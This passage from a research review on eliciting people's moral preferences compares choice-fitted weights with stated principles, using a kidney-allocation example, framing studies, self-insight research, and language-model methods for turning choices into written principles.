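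The team took the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that participants changed how they decided. The gap could also be noise, because a person with fixed weights who answers close calls erratically would fall below 88% too. A fairer baseline would simulate respondents with fixed weights and the same error rate as the real ones. Models fitted to 14 of Ruth's answers from each of her two sittings would disagree on roughly one random pair in six even if her weights stayed the same.

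Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was only −0.12. This decline is harder to explain by noise, which should be as large after two days as after eight. They then split participants at the median on response stability and on model stability. By this split, 147 people were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one.

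Prediction error was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. The gap was smallest for a single language model trained on everyone and largest for a neural network fitted to each participant. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because noise in a person's answers lowers both stability scores and makes the answers harder to predict. More tellingly, errors for the doubly unstable group grew as the predicted answers lay further from the training session, a pattern found for three of the four training sessions tested.

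The people with stable responses also changed over the sessions, relying more on their most important factor and less on the others. They may have become tired or bored, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Their early answers are the better guide if it was fatigue or boredom, and their later ones if it was reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

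### Order, wording and the principles people accept

A person can give the same answer every time and still be influenced by how the question was asked. Some of the best evidence comes from professional philosophers, who might be expected to resist such influence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one, called Switch, a person diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, Push, the person stops the boxcar by pushing someone into its path.

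Order changed the judgments of all groups by similar amounts. It also seemed to change which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the *doctrine of double effect*, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, repeated the test in 2015 with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They added a variant, Drop, in which the person uses a trapdoor instead of pushing. The order of the cases again affected how people judged them. Respondents rated Push and Switch as equally bad 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it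 came second. The effect was no smaller among philosophers, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion. Asking people to reflect, with an enforced delay of 15 seconds, did not reduce it either.

The effect on principles did not replicate. 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, as did 62% of those who saw it second. Only 66 of the philosophers were both unfamiliar with earlier research of this kind and tested in conditions close to the original study's. That is too few to rule out the original effect, but the 2012 result is no longer good evidence that order alone changes the principles people accept.

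The choice of cases may still matter. Among the non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop, although the two cases are equivalent under the doctrine. They may have disliked the physical contact in Push and then accepted a principle under which the act is wrong for a different reason. If an elicitor shows Ruth vivid cases before asking for her principles, she may likewise endorse a principle because of her reaction to a detail that the principle doesn't concern.

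Wording had a larger effect than order. When the 2015 study described two disaster programmes in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers preferred the risky one, compared with 32% when it described the same programmes in terms of lives saved. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), a preregistered study, tested five framing effects on philosophers and laypeople. The deaths-or-lives effect was the largest and appeared in both groups. Describing the diversion of a shark as "saving" five swimmers or "killing" one clearly affected only the laypeople's judgments. Neither group showed a supposed bias between judging one's own acts and other people's.

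Moral judgments can reverse depending on whether people rate acts separately or compare them. According to *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 participants, people who judged acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few, but people who judged the two acts side by side thought the opposite.

Most of these results compare groups, so they don't show how many individuals would contradict themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers also need to give both versions to the same person. The elicitor could ask Ruth in one sitting who should get the kidney, and in another who should go without it, with the cases in a different order. If she says the parent should get it under the first wording and go without it under the second, the wording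 may determine her answer, though one reversal could be noise.

### Telling noise, bias and a change of mind apart

| Likely cause | Evidence it leaves | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention | Errors on obvious cases or failed attention checks | Discard the affected answers, or the whole sitting if there are many |
| Noise on close calls | Switching back and forth between patients with similar scores | Keep every answer and let the model average them |
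| Bias | Answers that follow the wording, side or order | Use each version equally often, then ask about the difference |
| Change of mind | A lasting switch, with related cases moving the same way | Ask again, and fit earlier and later answers separately |

Response stability alone can't distinguish these causes. Suppose Ruth sees one case in six sessions and answers B, B, B, A, A, A. She would score 50%, just as she would for B, A, A, B, A, B. The first sequence looks like a change of mind, but three Bs and three As in random order would produce a clean switch, in either direction, one time in ten. If a second, related case switched at the same point and in the same direction, the chance of both happening by luck would be one in 200.

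The fitted weights can also help distinguish a change in priorities from growing inconsistency, which shrinks all the weights but leaves the exchange rates between them unchanged. If Ruth's weight per child fell from 0.80 to 0.40 while her weight per year stayed at 0.10, a child would be worth four years instead of eight, which would suggest that her priorities had changed. The analyst can fit the sittings together, first letting only the overall size of the weights differ between sittings, then letting the exchange rate differ too. If the second step improves the log-likelihood by more than 1.92, that is evidence of a real change in priorities. Ruth's 28 answers are far too few for this test to detect any but an enormous change.

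Discarding an answer requires evidence of inattention that doesn't depend on whether the answer fits the model. Speed is poor evidence, since stability in Boerstler's second study was 93% with or without the answers that took less than three seconds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on comparisons where people strongly preferred one response. This gives cleaner data, but in a moral profile it would remove the close calls, which are the most informative about a person's exchange rates between moral considerations.

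Genuine changes of mind may be uncommon over short periods. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that reasoned reconsideration could not easily explain the changes in people's moral judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to the same AI response. In one, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The paper attributes 14 cases to preferences constructed while answering, and only one to a genuine preference that had changed.

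Over longer periods, people may learn. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately, and they seemed to differ because the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented the community. Averaging the two sets would have mixed the earlier, less sensitive ratings with the later ones.

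When the pattern of answers doesn't show what caused an inconsistency, the elicitor should ask. The elicitor could show Ruth case 3 again with both of her earlier answers, and ask which she would give now and why. If she misread the waiting times, the elicitor can discard that answer. If she finds either choice of patient acceptable, the elicitor can record a tie. If she has come to think that children should count for less, the next step is for her to deliberately revise her other judgments, and an AI system built on her answers would need to be told whether to follow her earlier judgments or her revised ones. The elicitor should not tell her which answer came first or which one the model predicted, since she might choose that answer just to seem consistent.

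## Comparing inferred weights with what people say and do

Asking Ruth about her answers helps only if she knows how she reached them. She says medical benefit alone should decide who gets a kidney, but the weights that best explain her choices make one child worth eight years of life. The elicitor can measure this gap between stated and inferred weights with just a questionnaire and her list of choices. Ruth might also judge imaginary patients one way and act differently if she had a real kidney to give. To measure that gap, the elicitor has to watch her make a real choice that involves the same factors, which is much harder to arrange.

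### Measuring self-insight

*Self-insight* is how closely a person's stated weights match their inferred weights. Researchers usually measure it by correlating the two across the factors. Suppose Ruth's cases covered gains of 0 to 25 years, 0 to 2 children and 0 to 10 years of waiting. With her weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.05, the three factors can add at most 2.5, 1.6 and 0.5 to a patient's score.

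| Factor | Points Ruth gives it | Inferred share of summed ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years gained | 100 | 54 |
| Children | 0 | 35 |
| Years waited | 0 | 11 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.84, which most researchers would call high, even though Ruth gave no points to children, the factor that decided two of her first four answers. With only three factors, a person can get a high correlation largely by naming the most important one correctly. The average difference between the columns, about 30 points, shows the disagreement better, and the elicitor should also look at each factor separately. Testing her stated rule on new choices would also understate the disagreement, because the rule would predict them almost as well as her true weights would.

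The meaning of points also depends on the range of cases a person has in mind. Suppose another respondent gives 60 points to years and 40 to children. If they were thinking of gains of up to 25 years and families of up to two children, they gave 2.4 points per year and 20 per child, so a child is worth 8.3 years. If they were thinking of gains of up to only 10 years, a child is worth 3.3. The elicitor can state the ranges in the question, or ask for the exchange rate directly, as in "How many more years would a childless patient have to gain before you chose them over a parent of one?" The answer is in the same units as the fitted rate, so the elicitor can check whether it falls inside the interval around that rate.

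### The case against self-reports

In 1960, Hoffman compared judges' points with their fitted weights and found that they matched well for one judge and badly for another. In 1971, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed comparisons of this kind and concluded that people overestimate the weight they give to minor factors and underestimate how much they depend on one or two major ones.

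Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued more generally, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In their view, people explain a judgment using a theory about what would plausibly cause it, so the explanation is correct only when the theory happens to be.

One of their examples is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help them. All of them credited the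 twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

In a later experiment, people who had taken a dummy pill accepted four times as much electric current as others did. The researchers thought these people blamed the pill for the palpitations and trembling that came with the shocks. But only three of the twelve reported thinking this. When the experimenter explained the theory, the pill-takers typically said it probably applied to other people.

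Ruth is better placed than these people to report what influenced her judgments. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it is both noticeable and plausible, and a row labelled "children" in a table of patients is both. But someone who believes that only medical benefit should count may find it implausible that anything else did, and may then report that principle instead of what influenced their judgment.

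Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser found similar evidence about moral principles in 2006. They asked people to judge pairs of stories that differed in one respect, and then to justify any difference in their verdicts. Among people whose verdicts followed the principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it, about 80% could give that reason. About 60% could do so for the principle that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. Only about 30% could state the distinction behind the doctrine of double effect, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. This distinction is also the hardest of the three to put into words, so some people may have sensed it without being able to phrase it. Either way, someone relying on interviews alone would usually miss it.

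### Were the tests fair?

Dividing 100 points among factors is an unfamiliar task, and people may do it badly even if they know how they judge. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, therefore tested recognition. They showed each person the fitted policies of several judges, including that person's own, and many could pick out their own. These people evidently knew something about their policies that had not shown up in the usual comparison of weights.

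Doctors did less well on a similar task. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own policy from descriptions of how they and their colleagues prescribed. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated themselves than the one researchers had fitted to their decisions. Doctors who can't recognise their own earlier statements may be having trouble with the format, so the result is weaker evidence of poor self-insight than it first seems.

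A second study in the same paper recorded which information 30 doctors looked at while they made prescribing judgments. The doctors' ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their judgments. They may have mistaken what they attended to for what swayed them. This limits what an elicitor can learn from an information board. If Ruth keeps opening "how many children?", she is interested in the number, but it may still have no effect on her choice.

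The fitted weights can be wrong too. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes every test of self-insight as a comparison between two attempts to recover the judge's policy, the researcher's statistical one and the judge's verbal one. If they disagree, either could be wrong. For example, a respondent who cares only whether a patient has any children is right to say that the number doesn't matter. But an analyst who fits a straight line to the judgments will find a weight for each child and may conclude that the respondent has poor insight.

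### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Across their five studies, 723 participants made choices and 421 others tried to work out how someone else had chosen. In two studies, people chose between imaginary rental homes described by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, they chose between real films described by ratings of features such as plot and dialogue, and later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

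Each person made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it. Afterwards they rated on a 100-point scale how much they had cared about each feature. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how closely each matched what they had done: deciding by a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature used, and noting only which option is better on a feature, not by how much.

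The researchers fitted full weighing and various combinations of the shortcuts to each person's choices, and found that only 40% of people used full weighing. Earlier studies that assumed that everyone weighs everything had therefore compared many people's reports with the wrong model.

| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
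| Same, without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who identified all their shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used only one feature, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, but the correlations remained high without these people. The correlation for films may be lower partly because real films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue as well, which makes the fitted weights less certain.

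People knew which features mattered to them better than they knew how they had combined them. Their accuracy of 35% to 47% in identifying the right combination of shortcuts was well above the 17% or so expected from guessing, but still below half. Similarly, most participants in the kidney interviews said that weighing described their approach best, although half of them used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. An elicitor can therefore trust Ruth's account of which features mattered more than her account of how she combined them.

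People could report their weights accurately without introspection, by looking back over their choices and inferring the weights as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues gave each observer all of one decider's choices and paid the observers for accuracy. Observers' reports correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the deciders' own reports. The deciders were more accurate even though nobody paid them to be, so they had some source of knowledge that observers lacked. That source could be something other than introspection, such as memories of past choices, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their weights more accurately, which counts against memory as the explanation.

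These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three people predicted.

The accuracy of people's self-insight ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether reasoning ability, attention, experience or questionnaires about self-reflection predicted it, but none did so reliably. So an elicitor can't screen for self-insight by asking people how well they know themselves.

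The findings about choosing homes may not carry over to allocating kidneys. Morris and colleagues note that in social choices, people may hide their biases or prefer not to know about them. Someone who readily admits to wanting a big kitchen may not want to admit, or even notice, that they favour parents or penalise drinkers. The participants also reported how they had chosen, while Ruth said what *should* decide before she had seen any cases. Her rule may be a sincere statement of principle that was never meant to describe her choices. The elicitor should ask her both what should decide and how she chose. The elicitor should also copy the study's instruction to pay attention to how one is choosing, which is easy to add.

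Keswani and colleagues did make this comparison for kidney cases, in their study of moral change over several sessions, but only with the 132 people who completed all five sessions. These participants scored each of the eight factors from −3 to 3 for its influence on their choices, then ranked the factors, and could also describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers compared the answers with Shapley values calculated from the participants' choices. They report how the gap differed between groups, but give no overall correlation to compare with Morris's.

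The people who gave the most stable answers had scores furthest from their inferred weights. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people used very few factors but still reported several as relevant, the pattern Slovic and Lichtenstein described. The scale may have caused part of the gap. Someone whose choices depend 80% on one factor and 10% on each of two others might honestly score them 3, 1 and 1, which works out at 60%, 20% and 20%. The more a person relies on one factor, the more a short scale understates it. Rankings don't have this problem, and the groups did not differ significantly on them.

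### What people say they want from AI answers

Users of AI systems often state their priorities in settings pages and custom instructions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined how well such statements match what people reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's answers were factual, safe, creative and so on, then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 scored answers from 21 models.

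To test whether people rewarded the attributes they had named, the researchers first measured those attributes from the text. For example, they measured factual content by counting figures and capitalised words, and safety by counting cautionary phrases. On these measures, stated priorities barely predicted the weights in people's scores. When a person rated an attribute one standard deviation more important relative to their other priorities, its weight in their scores was 0.08 points higher on average, a difference that chance could easily produce.

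The researchers then gave each model a profile of how factual, safe or creative other participants had found its answers. With this measure, the same rise in stated importance went with an average increase of 0.93 points. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average was −0.06, so a general liking for good models does not by itself explain the match. People who said they wanted facts favoured models that others found factual, but they did not favour answers with more figures.

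Averaging explains some of this improvement, because a profile pools many people's impressions, which makes it more reliable than a word count. The effect is also small compared with the 52 points that one participant's scores typically spanned within a conversation. But a researcher using only the text measures would have concluded that people don't know what they want from an AI system.

Answer length had the strongest link to scores of any feature, though the survey never mentioned it. Among answers to the same message, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. Chen and colleagues found that participants' relative priorities did not predict how much length mattered to them, but specific requests in their written comments did. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer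 answers gave it more. If this linear relationship holds at the extreme, someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would have a length weight about 6 points lower, enough to cancel the average preference for long answers.

Requests about length in earlier conversations also predicted the weight on length in later ones, so people weren't only describing scores they had just given. The search for these requests missed roughly four in five of them, and about a quarter of its hits were wrong. These errors make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but an elicitor could avoid most of them by asking people directly how long they want answers to be.

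Participants also rated how much each attribute had led them to prefer their favourite answer. These ratings closely followed how factual, helpful or safe they thought the answer was, and had little connection with its measured features. The ratings are useful as a record of people's impressions, but they don't show whether an answer seemed more informative because it was longer.

Personal information did little to help predict which answers people would prefer. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding a participant's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and the largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points. Switching to a better shared model added 1.11 points.

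Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants, especially in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations per person were too few to measure these differences. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. The kidney studies, by contrast, had hundreds of answers from each participant.

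Ruth's rule raises the same measurement question. She said "medical benefit", and the researcher took this to mean years of life gained. Suppose she believes that parents take their anti-rejection drugs more reliably, and so doubts that a childless patient would gain all the years listed. She would then treat having children as a sign of medical benefit, and her choices in cases 1 and 3 would fit her rule after all.

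### Hypothetical cases and real choices

Ruth's patients are all imaginary, so her answers have no consequences for anyone. In 2018 the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets published an experiment with a moral dilemma that seemed real. Each participant stood before two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. A machine was about to give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shocks, but participants didn't know that.

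Eighty-four percent of the people who faced the cages pressed the button. In a separate group who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would press it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 18 people in 100 would act differently from how they say they would. The true number could be higher, because people who would say yes but not press offset people who would say no but press.

Participants also answered a set of traditional dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, although they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. This is a serious reason to doubt that judgments predict conduct, but the test was hard to pass because the dilemmas were about human deaths, while the experiment involved painful shocks to mice. Each participant also made only one real choice, and most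 chose alike, which left little variation to predict. A profile based on many kidney judgments might predict real kidney decisions better, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

The elicitor can't give Ruth real kidneys to allocate just to complete her profile. If she were a doctor or sat on an allocation committee, the elicitor could fit weights to her past decisions and compare them with the weights from her imaginary cases. But real patients' features are often correlated, and records leave out things she knew at the time. So the fitted weight for having children could include the effect of something unrecorded, such as parents' better health.

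The comparison also has to be about the same question. Boerstler's team asked who *should* get the kidney. A doctor might think that the parent should get it, but give it to the other patient because hospital rules require it. The doctor's judgment and conduct would then differ because of a constraint on the doctor's actions, not because of a lapse or lack of insight.

### What people click on and what they say they want

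Social media companies have the opposite problem from Ruth's elicitor. They have vast records of what people do but few of their considered judgments. They usually rank posts by *engagement*, meaning behaviour such as clicks, replies and time spent, on the assumption that people choose what they want.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan questioned this assumption in a 2022 paper that mathematically models a user with two decision-making systems, one impulsive and one reflective. The reflective system weighs what the user gets from a post against other uses of the time. But if the next post is tempting enough, the impulsive system keeps the user scrolling anyway.

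Suppose a user has a 90% chance of continuing after each video in feed A and a 50% chance in feed B, so on average they watch ten videos in A and two in B. Each video takes time that the user could have spent on something worth 3 units of satisfaction. If a video in A gives 2 units and one in B gives 5, an average evening with A leaves the user 10 units worse off, and one with B leaves them 4 units better off. The company sees that the user watches more videos in A and concludes that they prefer it.

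Even a company that wanted only to make its users happy would make this mistake if it could observe only their engagement. More engagement can be a good or bad sign depending on what changed in the content, since people also watch more when the videos get better. *The Inversion Problem*, a 2024 paper co-written by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proposes as a remedy that algorithms infer a person's mental state and not just predict behaviour.

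Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter in an audit published in 2025. They compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for users with the newest posts from accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The algorithm's selection contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen.

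The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have kept users among people who already agreed with them. So stated preferences are flawed too, and a person might reject the results of following them, just as they might regret an evening of scrolling.

Ruth's kidney choices fall somewhere between a click and a statement of principle. She has a table of facts, no stream of tempting posts, and as much time as she likes. So it would be rash to treat her choice in case 1 as an impulse and her rule as what she really wants. If she had never thought about orphaned children before she stated the rule, she may have considered it less carefully than the choice.

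### Finding the cause of a gap

An elicitor who finds a gap should start with the explanations that are easiest to rule out. Here is a workable order, using Ruth as an example.

1. *Noise.* With only 28 answers from Ruth, the gap could be luck. The quickest check is to show her more cases on which her rule and her weights disagree, such as a parent of two against a childless patient who would gain eight more years. She should pick the parent 69% of the time under her inferred weights, and 31% of the time if she follows her rule equally erratically. With 15 pairs of this kind, whichever patient she picks more often will point to the right account about 94% of the time. A single real act, such as pressing a button, is as noisy as a single answer.

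2. *Mismatched measures.* The elicitor should ask what Ruth means by medical benefit, then give her some pairs in which both patients will take their drugs reliably and the doctors are sure of the years gained. If children stop affecting her choices, they were standing in for something medical. The analyst should also check that her stated and inferred weights refer to the same ranges, and that a threshold or another rule wouldn't fit her choices better than a straight line.

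3. *Context.* Ruth may have been thinking of a national policy when she stated her rule, and of two particular people when she judged the cases. The elicitor can ask for her weights separately in each setting. If she wants a policy that ignores children but would favour a parent when choosing between two patients herself, both statements may be accurate, and she needs a profile for each setting. Weights can also vary with the subject. In the PRISM data, for example, length counted for more in conversations about controversial topics.

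4. *Poor insight.* If the gap is still there, the elicitor can ask Ruth how she made her choices and how many years a child was worth to her in them. A stranger who has seen the same choices should answer the same questions. If the stranger comes closer to the fitted weights, Ruth's report adds little to the choices themselves. She could also try to recognise her policy among several, worded as exchange rates. A person with poor insight will usually be surprised by the result. Someone who was hiding a preference may only pretend to be, and an anonymous questionnaire is more likely to get the truth from that person than another interview.

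5. *Weakness of will.* This means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. It fits Ruth only if she knows that the children swayed her, thinks that they shouldn't have, and expects them to sway her again. The elicitor can ask whether she would want someone to hold her to the rule in future cases, as a person might set a time limit on an app. If she says yes, even after seeing which parents would lose a kidney as a result, she probably regards those choices as lapses. If she hesitates, she may have doubts about the rule itself.

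## Using a language model to interview the person and word the principles

Working through those explanations takes many questions, which a language model can ask by interviewing Ruth about her choices. It can also turn a list of choices into written principles for her to accept or reject. She will find a written principle easier to argue with than a weight of 0.80. But a principle can sound right to her without matching what she does, so it needs the same tests on held-out cases as any set of weights.

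### Learning rules from ethicists' verdicts

The forerunner of this work, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), used logic instead of a language model. Its program learned principles from ethicists' verdicts by *inductive logic programming*, a search for a rule that accepts every example of one kind and none of the other. An ethicist told the program which of two actions was better and how far each satisfied or violated duties such as avoiding a collision. The program then looked for the minimum differences that separated the better actions from the worse ones.

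Ruth's first four answers show how such a search works.

1. The program starts with a rule that accepts every patient as preferable to every other.
2. It raises the requirements until the rule accepts no patient whom Ruth rejected. Demanding at least six more years of life than the rival is enough, because no rejected patient led by more than five.
3. It checks which of her choices the rule has lost. The rule still gives her answers in cases 2 and 4, but not in cases 1 and 3.
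4. It adds an alternative for the lost cases: the patient has more children and would gain at most 14 fewer years. This excludes the rejected parent in case 4, who would have gained 15 fewer.

The finished rule fits all four answers. But if a childless patient would gain ten more years than a parent, each patient meets one of the rule's alternatives, and GenEth counts that as a tie, even though Ruth hasn't judged such a case.

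One of the Andersons' examples concerns whether an automated system should take control of a car from its driver. Six cases produced a rule with five alternatives. One alternative favours the action that keeps better to the speed limit, unless that action is clearly worse at preventing harm to people. This distinguishes a driver speeding for no reason from one taking a passenger to hospital.

An ethicist can trace each part of the rule to the cases behind it. The program also detects when two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts. The ethicist then has to add a feature or grade an existing one more finely. This is a good way to find missing factors, but the rule has to fit every verdict, so if Ruth misread case 4, her error would become part of the rule.

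To test GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions in four subject areas. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This figure is inflated because 60% of the questions came from the cases used to learn the rules, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed 85% of the time.

### Letting a language model propose the principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write the candidate principles. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges answers by it. The inverse method starts from the judgments and searches for a short list of principles that lets a model reproduce as many of those judgments as possible.

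1. *Propose.* The model sees one pair and the person's choice, and suggests principles that would explain the choice. It does this for many pairs.
2. *Group.* A program puts principles with similar meanings together.
3. *Thin out.* The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. *Test.* The model applies each remaining principle to every judged pair and records whether it favours the first option, the second, or neither.
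5. *Filter.* The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or are wrong more often than right. It ranks the others by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top few.

A model then uses the list to predict choices that were not used in these steps. Ruth's four answers show why this last test is necessary.

| Candidate principle | Cases where it applies | Right | Wrong | Score |
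| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the patient who would gain more years | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the patient with more children | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Choose the patient who has waited less | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The top principle is almost certainly false. Ruth chose a parent in case 3 and a patient who would gain 15 more years in case 4, and both happened to have waited less. More cases in which waiting time varies independently of the other factors would expose the error. Findeis and colleagues warn, as Hoffman does, that a good fit doesn't reveal the person's actual reasons.

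The researchers tested the method on people's choices between AI responses, using 65 pairs to find the principles and 65 others to test them. The principles did not help GPT-4o predict the original choices, because its answers without them already matched most of those choices. When the researchers reversed every choice, agreement rose from 27% without the principles to 66% with them. So if Ruth's views resemble the model's defaults, a high score is weak evidence that the principles describe her views, and the analyst should also run the model on the same cases without the principles.

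The team also wrote a list for each of two people, one from 9 choices and the other from 12. Each person's list worked better for them than for the other person, but there were too few choices to hold some out for testing.

### Why a list of principles is not yet a rule

Suppose Ruth's list includes the principles of preferring patients who would gain more years and preferring patients with children. In case 1 these principles favor different patients. The list doesn't give either principle priority, so whoever applies it has to decide between them.

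Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, extracted principles from three datasets of choices between AI responses and applied the same principles in different ways. One method gave a language model the whole list and let it choose a response, while another picked the response that most of the principles favoured. These two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time. Language models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both found a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model repeated the task.

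Better principles helped somewhat. The team's refined method tests each candidate principle on a small sample, discards weak ones, and rewrites borderline ones using cases where they succeeded and failed. This raised agreement between the model's choice and the majority vote to 78%. On held-out pairs, the vote's accuracy rose from 61% to 65%, and the model's only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Both are far below the 90% in the kidney studies, probably in part because these datasets pool people who disagree.

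Clifford and colleagues also tried decision trees, which are easy to read but can mislead. A tree that reproduces a majority vote among an odd number d of principles needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) endpoints, or 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree that goes through the principles in a fixed order needs only 2d + 1, or 59. An analyst who insists on a small tree may therefore conclude that a person ranks their principles when the person adds them up.

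It is safer to state the exchange rate in Ruth's principle, as in "One child counts for about as much as eight years of life." A formula can then do the adding, so no model has to guess how the principles combine.

Putting judgments into words also loses information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one model describe a person's values from some of their ratings, and trained another to predict the rest from the description. They measured how much the description improved the log score over predictions made without information about the person. On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments, the best descriptions kept over 70% of the improvement from the raw ratings. The analyst should therefore keep Ruth's answers as well as her written profile.

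### Turning weights into sentences the person can edit

The moral dilemmas and film choices in *From Weights to Words* had no table of factors, so Wojtowicz and colleagues first had to work out how strongly each option expressed each of the ten dimensions their model had found. They used a language model to compare options two at a time, for example on which was more private, and a choice model to turn the comparisons into scores. They then linked these scores to a numerical representation of each option's text, which let them estimate a person's weights on the named dimensions.

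After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the choice implied. For films, a statement might say that the person loves emotional depth or is indifferent to it. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could move it to a different point on a five-step scale. The program then found the weights w that made this sum as small as possible:

−(log-likelihood of the choices) + (λ ÷ 2) × |w|² + (μ ÷ 2) × |w − e|²

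Here e is the weights implied by the person's edits, and |w − e|² is the sum of squared differences between w and e. The number μ sets how strongly the edits pull on the estimate, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. This works like pooling with other respondents, except that the estimate is pulled towards the person's own corrections instead of a group average.

The table compares profiles that used the edits with profiles based on the choices alone.

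| Type of edit | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference for edited profile, dilemmas | Preference for edited profile, films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Move on the scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Participants stated their preferences on a six-point question, where positive numbers favour the edited profile. People who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the edited profile, although it predicted their choices no better. The comparison isn't exact, because the accuracy figures come from settings the researchers tuned afterwards, while participants judged profiles made with the original settings. Even so, a person's approval of a profile is poor evidence that it is accurate. The edits helped prediction most when there were few choices, and helped less as choices accumulated.

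Editing the weights could cause a particular problem for Ruth. Her choices give a child a weight of 0.80, but she would probably correct this to zero because of her rule. If the program averaged the two figures, it would get 0.40, which makes a child worth four years and matches neither her choices nor her rule. The analyst should save the weights from before the edits, or the record won't show the gap between her judgments and her principles.

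### What an interview can find out

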